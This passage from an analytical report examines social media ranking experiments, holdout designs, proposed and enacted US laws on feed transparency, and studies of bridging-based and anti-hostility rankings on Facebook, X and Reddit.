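The problem is especially serious for a ranking designed to increase interaction between people. If nearly all the friends of a user in the holdout have the new ranking, they see more of that user's posts and comment more, so the user gets many of the extra conversations that were supposed to improve wellbeing. Comparing the two groups would understate this benefit as well as the harm from angrier publishers. The groups could have equal wellbeing even if the change had made everyone better off or everyone worse off.

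Researchers have to compare whole communities to capture these effects. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook reached their college, a change around 40% larger than the improvement from leaving it in 2020. The figure includes the effects of friends joining together. But the students were younger than most participants in the 2020 experiment, and Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the difference can't be attributed to network effects alone. The lack of a feed also means the study provides no evidence about ranking.

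A platform could run such a test deliberately by changing the ranking for some towns and not others. The cost is a much larger sample, because people in the same town resemble each other and each additional answer supplies less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers from each town and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same town. With 1,000 answers per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would then take about 430,000 answers in each group, from 430 towns. Even an experiment this large would miss changes by national newspapers, because towns in both groups get the same articles.

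### Proposals to require long-term holdouts

Platforms have little commercial reason to run tests like these. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. Some researchers therefore want the law to require longer tests.

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers one definition of what those tests should measure. The institute wants recommenders to serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking" preferences. It ranks settings that users choose themselves as the best evidence of these preferences, followed by sources such as the accounts they follow, survey answers and predictions based on those answers. It also recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control, which could reveal that a platform is failing its users even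 when its own measures look good.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turns this into legal duties that any American state could adopt. A platform that uses personal data to rank items would have to:

- set its recommender, by default, to maximise at least one measure of long-term user value, with suitable measures for minors
- keep at least one group of users exempt from design changes for 12 months or more
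- publish its measures of long-term user value every year, with the results for the holdout and for everyone else
- pay for an independent audit of the holdout and the published results every year
- disclose the goals and measures by which it judges the teams that design its recommenders

Users could claim at least $5,000 for each violation. The emphasis on defaults is sensible because few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

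A year-long holdout would have been long enough to detect the recovery in watch time that YouTube saw within three months of demoting low-quality videos, but perhaps not the reversal that Facebook reported after two years. The holdout would also make it harder for a company to publish only the favourable part of a result. But the bill lets each platform choose its own measures, including predictions based on survey data. A company could comply by reporting predicted satisfaction, much as Google did in its test, without asking anyone about their wellbeing or regrets.

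The bill also sets no minimum size for the holdout, leaving its design to later rules, and it covers only users in the state that adopts it. If a platform with 3 million users in that state kept 1% of them in the holdout and surveyed them all, a 2% response rate would give it 600 answers from the holdout. It could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.11 SD or larger, nearly twice the effect of leaving Facebook, however many answers it collected from other users. A yearly report of "no difference" would therefore mean very little. Regulators could prevent this by requiring platforms to report a margin of error and keep a holdout large enough to detect a stated effect.

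A holdout also keeps its users on last year's system, which may already have maximised engagement. The comparison would show whether a year of changes had made things better or worse, but not whether either system was good for people. With only one holdout, the comparison would also combine the effects of every change made that year.

In 2026, legislators introduced the full model bill in the Illinois Senate and versions of it in both Minnesota chambers, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) copies the 12-month holdout, the yearly disclosure and the audit almost word for word. As of April 2026, the legislature's record of the bill shows its introduction on 11 March and an additional author six days later, but no vote. An Alabama bill,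 HB 171, includes the disclosure of ranking weights and better user controls but not the holdouts, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026).

Minnesota has enacted a weaker requirement. Under a law amended by the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, social media platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must also publish how each version affected people's viewing of content that users rate as high or low quality, that matches or contradicts users' stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. The required figures include time spent by the heaviest users, up to the 99.9th percentile, which an average would not show. The law doesn't require platforms to run any experiment for a year or to measure wellbeing. The amended section takes effect on 1 July 2027.

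In August, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced a settlement between Meta and American states, subject to court approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and the option of a feed that is not personalised. An independent auditor would check compliance. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that summaries of the auditor's findings would be public and that most of the duties would last ten years. The announced terms do not include a holdout.

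These limits are a much larger intervention than new ranking weights, and would reach whole groups of friends at once. Scientific American reports that the settlement would also set up a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online. If Meta introduced the limits in different school districts at different times, in random order, the foundation could compare teenagers whose friends all had the limits with teenagers whose friends did not yet. If the limits start everywhere on the same day, the foundation will have no such comparison group.

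## Five alternative rankings tested on Facebook, X and Reddit

Researchers can test a new ranking without a platform's help by using a browser extension to rerank its feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings this way on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the American presidential election. They mainly aimed to reduce affective polarisation, the tendency to like people in one's own party and dislike those in the other. The team chose two rankings itself and took the other three from a competition with academic judges.

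When a participant opened one of the sites on a computer, the extension requested about the first 50 posts and sent their text to the team's server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts, and it returned the new list after half a second. Advertisements and pictures without text stayed in place. The control group's feeds went through the same server and came back in the platform's own order after the same delay, so loading time can't explain any difference between the groups.

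More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, of whom 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Participants had to use Chrome and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. All of them answered a survey when they joined. The team received 5,700 responses to a second survey in the week before the election and 3,739 to a third in January, shortly before the inauguration. By then two of the rankings had run for four months and the other three for about three.

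The team registered its primary outcomes before it changed any feeds. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists ten, including affective polarisation, support for partisan violence, empathy across party lines, political knowledge, experiences on the platforms, mental health and time spent.

### How software recognises bridging content

Bridging-based ranking moves up posts that people on both sides of a divide would value, or that discuss a subject in a way that helps them understand each other. Facebook had already found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be better, but Stray's team couldn't see who else had liked a post, so its software had to assess posts from their text.

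The team's own two rankings used classifiers from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments. Google had people label about 12,000 comments from online forums and trained a language model to predict the labels. The simpler ranking averages a post's scores for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other also subtracts points for hostile content:

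score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" is the team's name for a group of manipulative qualities, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. "Toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

In an invented example, a man tells a moving story about losing his job and blames the idiots who voted for the other party. His post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.7 for persuasion and 0.5 for toxicity. A dry explanation of a tax bill scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0 on the same measures. The simpler ranking puts his post first, by 0.6 to 0.4. With the subtractions, his post scores 0 and the explanation scores 0.35.

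Such classifiers can learn the wrong thing. The team dropped one for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment.

Diverse Approval, one of the competition's winners, uses a language model to estimate, on a scale of one to five, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would each find a post. The lower of the two estimates is the bridging score, which must be at least 3, so a post that scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans fails. The team did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

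| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by their bridging scores |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted points for persuasion and toxicity |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California |
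| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

### The pooled results

The team had planned to combine all five rankings and compare them with the control group. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
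| Gap in warmth between own party and other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points | −3.0 to +0.1 |
| User experience | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 SD | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD | −0.114 to +0.066 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | +0.17 to +0.47 |

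The polarisation index combines questions about how warmly people feel towards each party with questions about how comfortable they are having friends in each. Participants typically rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, and the rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points, or 4%. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap among Americans has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. However, the change in the warmth gap alone was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

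About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other. Neither change was significant on its own. Many people who would welcome more warmth towards the other party would have mixed feelings about less warmth towards their own.

Participants rated their wellbeing by reporting how often they had felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their days interesting. The experiment could reliably detect only average effects of about 0.05 standard deviations or more, which is nearly as large as the effect of leaving Facebook altogether. It therefore gives good evidence that these rankings did not change wellbeing much, but it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

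The experience index is a user-level survey that asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen something "bad for the world". A fall in the index means worse experiences overall, but the published tables do not break the results down by question.

### Which rankings produced the changes

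The table below separates the five rankings. A dagger marks results that were significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
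| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Add News and the ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation by almost the same amount, but of the two, only Add News significantly worsened people's experience. Challenging Stereotypes worsened it about as much and did not significantly reduce polarisation.

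The team offers several explanations. Bad news is upsetting, and people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that participants may have valued. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team adds that it had not refined the rankings by testing them with users first. The index may also be partly responsible, because someone who reads an accurate report about a massacre could reasonably say they had seen something bad for the world, even if they were glad to be informed.

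Combining bridging with the demotion of toxic posts looks like the best of the five rankings. The experiment found no significant loss in experience from it, but a loss is still possible, because the interval for the effect runs from about −0.053 to +0.021 SD, which includes the average loss across all five rankings. The experiment also did not establish that demoting toxic posts improved the results, because the difference between the two Perspective rankings was not statistically significant.

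### Did engagement really hold up?

The alternative rankings changed time spent by about −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive, but they are small only in absolute terms, because participants' daily use on their computers averaged under six minutes on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. No large platform would consider a 7% change small, since Kuaishou treats even a 0.1% change in watch time as meaningful.

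Total time on all three platforms, the registered measure, fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with an interval from a 5% loss to almost no change. The paper's title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which the data neither confirm nor contradict.

The pooled times are also almost identical to the results for the two Perspective rankings alone, so they do not represent all five. A simple average of the five would give X a gain of 0.13 minutes, less than half the published figure. The likely cause is the statistical method, which compares people who joined on the same day and were equally far into the experiment on the same date. The three competition rankings started about a month late, so most of their users had no matching users in the control group.

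The team says it does not know why time spent fell on Facebook and rose on X. Chance may be part of the explanation. Before the rankings changed, the treated groups together had spent about 10% more time on Facebook than the control group and 14% less on X, though neither difference was statistically significant. If these differences were partly temporary, the treated groups' time would have fallen on Facebook and risen on X, relative to the control group, even if the new rankings had no effect.

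### How firm is the fall in polarisation?

An experiment with ten outcomes would have a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% significance threshold by luck, if the outcomes were independent and none had really changed. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, the team intended to correct its primary outcomes for this, but the published significance levels are uncorrected.

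A simple, strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of outcomes, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. The result for user experience (p ≈ 0.002) would still be significant, but the result for polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not. By this standard, the evidence that the rankings made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile.

All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarisation, but they were all compared with the same control group, so chance variation in that group would shift every estimate the same way. The result also seems to depend on X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the rankings changed, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant.

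Many participants dropped out. The team had hoped for up to 12,000 answers to the last survey but got fewer than 4,000. People in the treatment and control groups were equally likely to answer later surveys, which makes a serious bias less likely but does not rule it out.

Other limits could have hidden a larger effect. The extension did not work on phones, and it recorded less than nine minutes a day of active use on the three sites, although more than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. The participants' friends and favourite accounts also kept posting for the old rankings, as in Facebook's own tests, so the experiment missed how rankings affect what people post, which Clementson describes in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026).

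Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would therefore reduce polarisation more. That is plausible, since politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively, but they would also have a reason to write posts that the classifier wrongly rates as constructive. A campaign could open every attack with a touching personal story and a few polite phrases, much as publishers adapted to Facebook's points for comments in 2018.

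### Ten days with fewer hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a shorter experiment on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. The experiment changed only one kind of content and measured people's feelings while they scrolled. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

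A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

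| Measure (scale of 0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects of similar size, which makes it more likely that the posts caused them. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so it's unlikely that many guessed what answers the researchers expected.

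Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points found by Piccardi and colleagues and suggest that the results may be replicating. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also include cooler feelings towards one's own.

Mood improved, but perhaps only very briefly. The extension placed its questions in the feed just after a hostile post, or where one would have been, so the answers compare people who had just read such a post with people who had not. When the researchers asked after the experiment how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, they found no significant differences. This later survey does not support the suggestion in Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) that demoting these posts might improve people's experience overall.

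Stray's team also used surveys in the feed to ask people whether reading it made them angry, sad or disgusted, and found no change. But the team received only 2,297 answers, while Piccardi's participants answered more than 16,000 surveys about their emotions. Stray's longer experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one Piccardi's team found.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement either. People liked 4.15% of posts when their feeds had fewer hostile posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A drop of one-sixth would matter a lot to a platform, but the sample was too small to show whether it was more than chance. The participants were also unusual in that they used X in a web browser and were willing to have their feeds altered, as the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research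 shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025).

### Why switching to a chronological feed had no such effect

Piccardi's extension reduced hostility between parties in a week. Switching feeds for seven weeks did not reduce it in the 2026 *Nature* study of X by Gauthier and colleagues, so too little time is unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

A better explanation is that switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the study, posts by political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one, so removing the ranking left most of them in place. Piccardi's extension, by contrast, removed about 90% of the hostile posts from view.

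Turning off X's ranking raised the share of posts from news outlets from 11% to 27%, a larger increase than Add News could produce, but did not reduce polarisation. Perhaps the choice of outlets matters, since Add News drew on the left, right and centre, while a chronological feed contains only the outlets a person already follows. To test this, researchers would need to add the same amount of news from outlets that participants had chosen themselves.

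These results are relevant to governments that see chronological feeds as a remedy. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a move by Australia's government to make such feeds the default. This may not make existing users less hostile. New users might be affected more, because the algorithm would not have influenced whom they follow.

### When the benefit goes to other people

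A platform that judged Add News by its users' experience would reject it. But reducing hostility, like promoting election coverage in a newspaper, is partly meant to benefit other people, here the users' colleagues and neighbours who vote differently. The measured loss to users was small, and their wellbeing did not detectably fall.

The benefit to others is less certain than the downside. Feelings about the other party are a surrogate for that benefit. They matter most if they lead people to support violence, reject compromise or treat opponents badly, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether they do. In their experiment, neither support for partisan violence nor empathy with the other side changed significantly. But general trust in other people, a more direct sign of a social benefit, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

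The trade-off may also be avoidable. If a larger experiment confirmed that demoting toxic posts reduces hostility without making people's experience worse, there would be little reason to prefer a ranking that makes it worse.

Consent is a harder problem. The participants had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, but a platform that adopted one of these rankings for everyone would be trying to change how people feel about political parties, including their own. Many people would welcome this kind of induced preference shift. Applying it equally to both parties makes it fairer, but someone who thinks the other party is dangerous may regard feeling warmer towards it as a mistake.

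Letting people choose the ranking removes much of this objection. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that gives weight to posts that seem constructive, which can include angry posts and strong disagreement. More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. But people who choose a constructive feed are probably already less hostile than average, and those who enjoy fights can keep their current feed.
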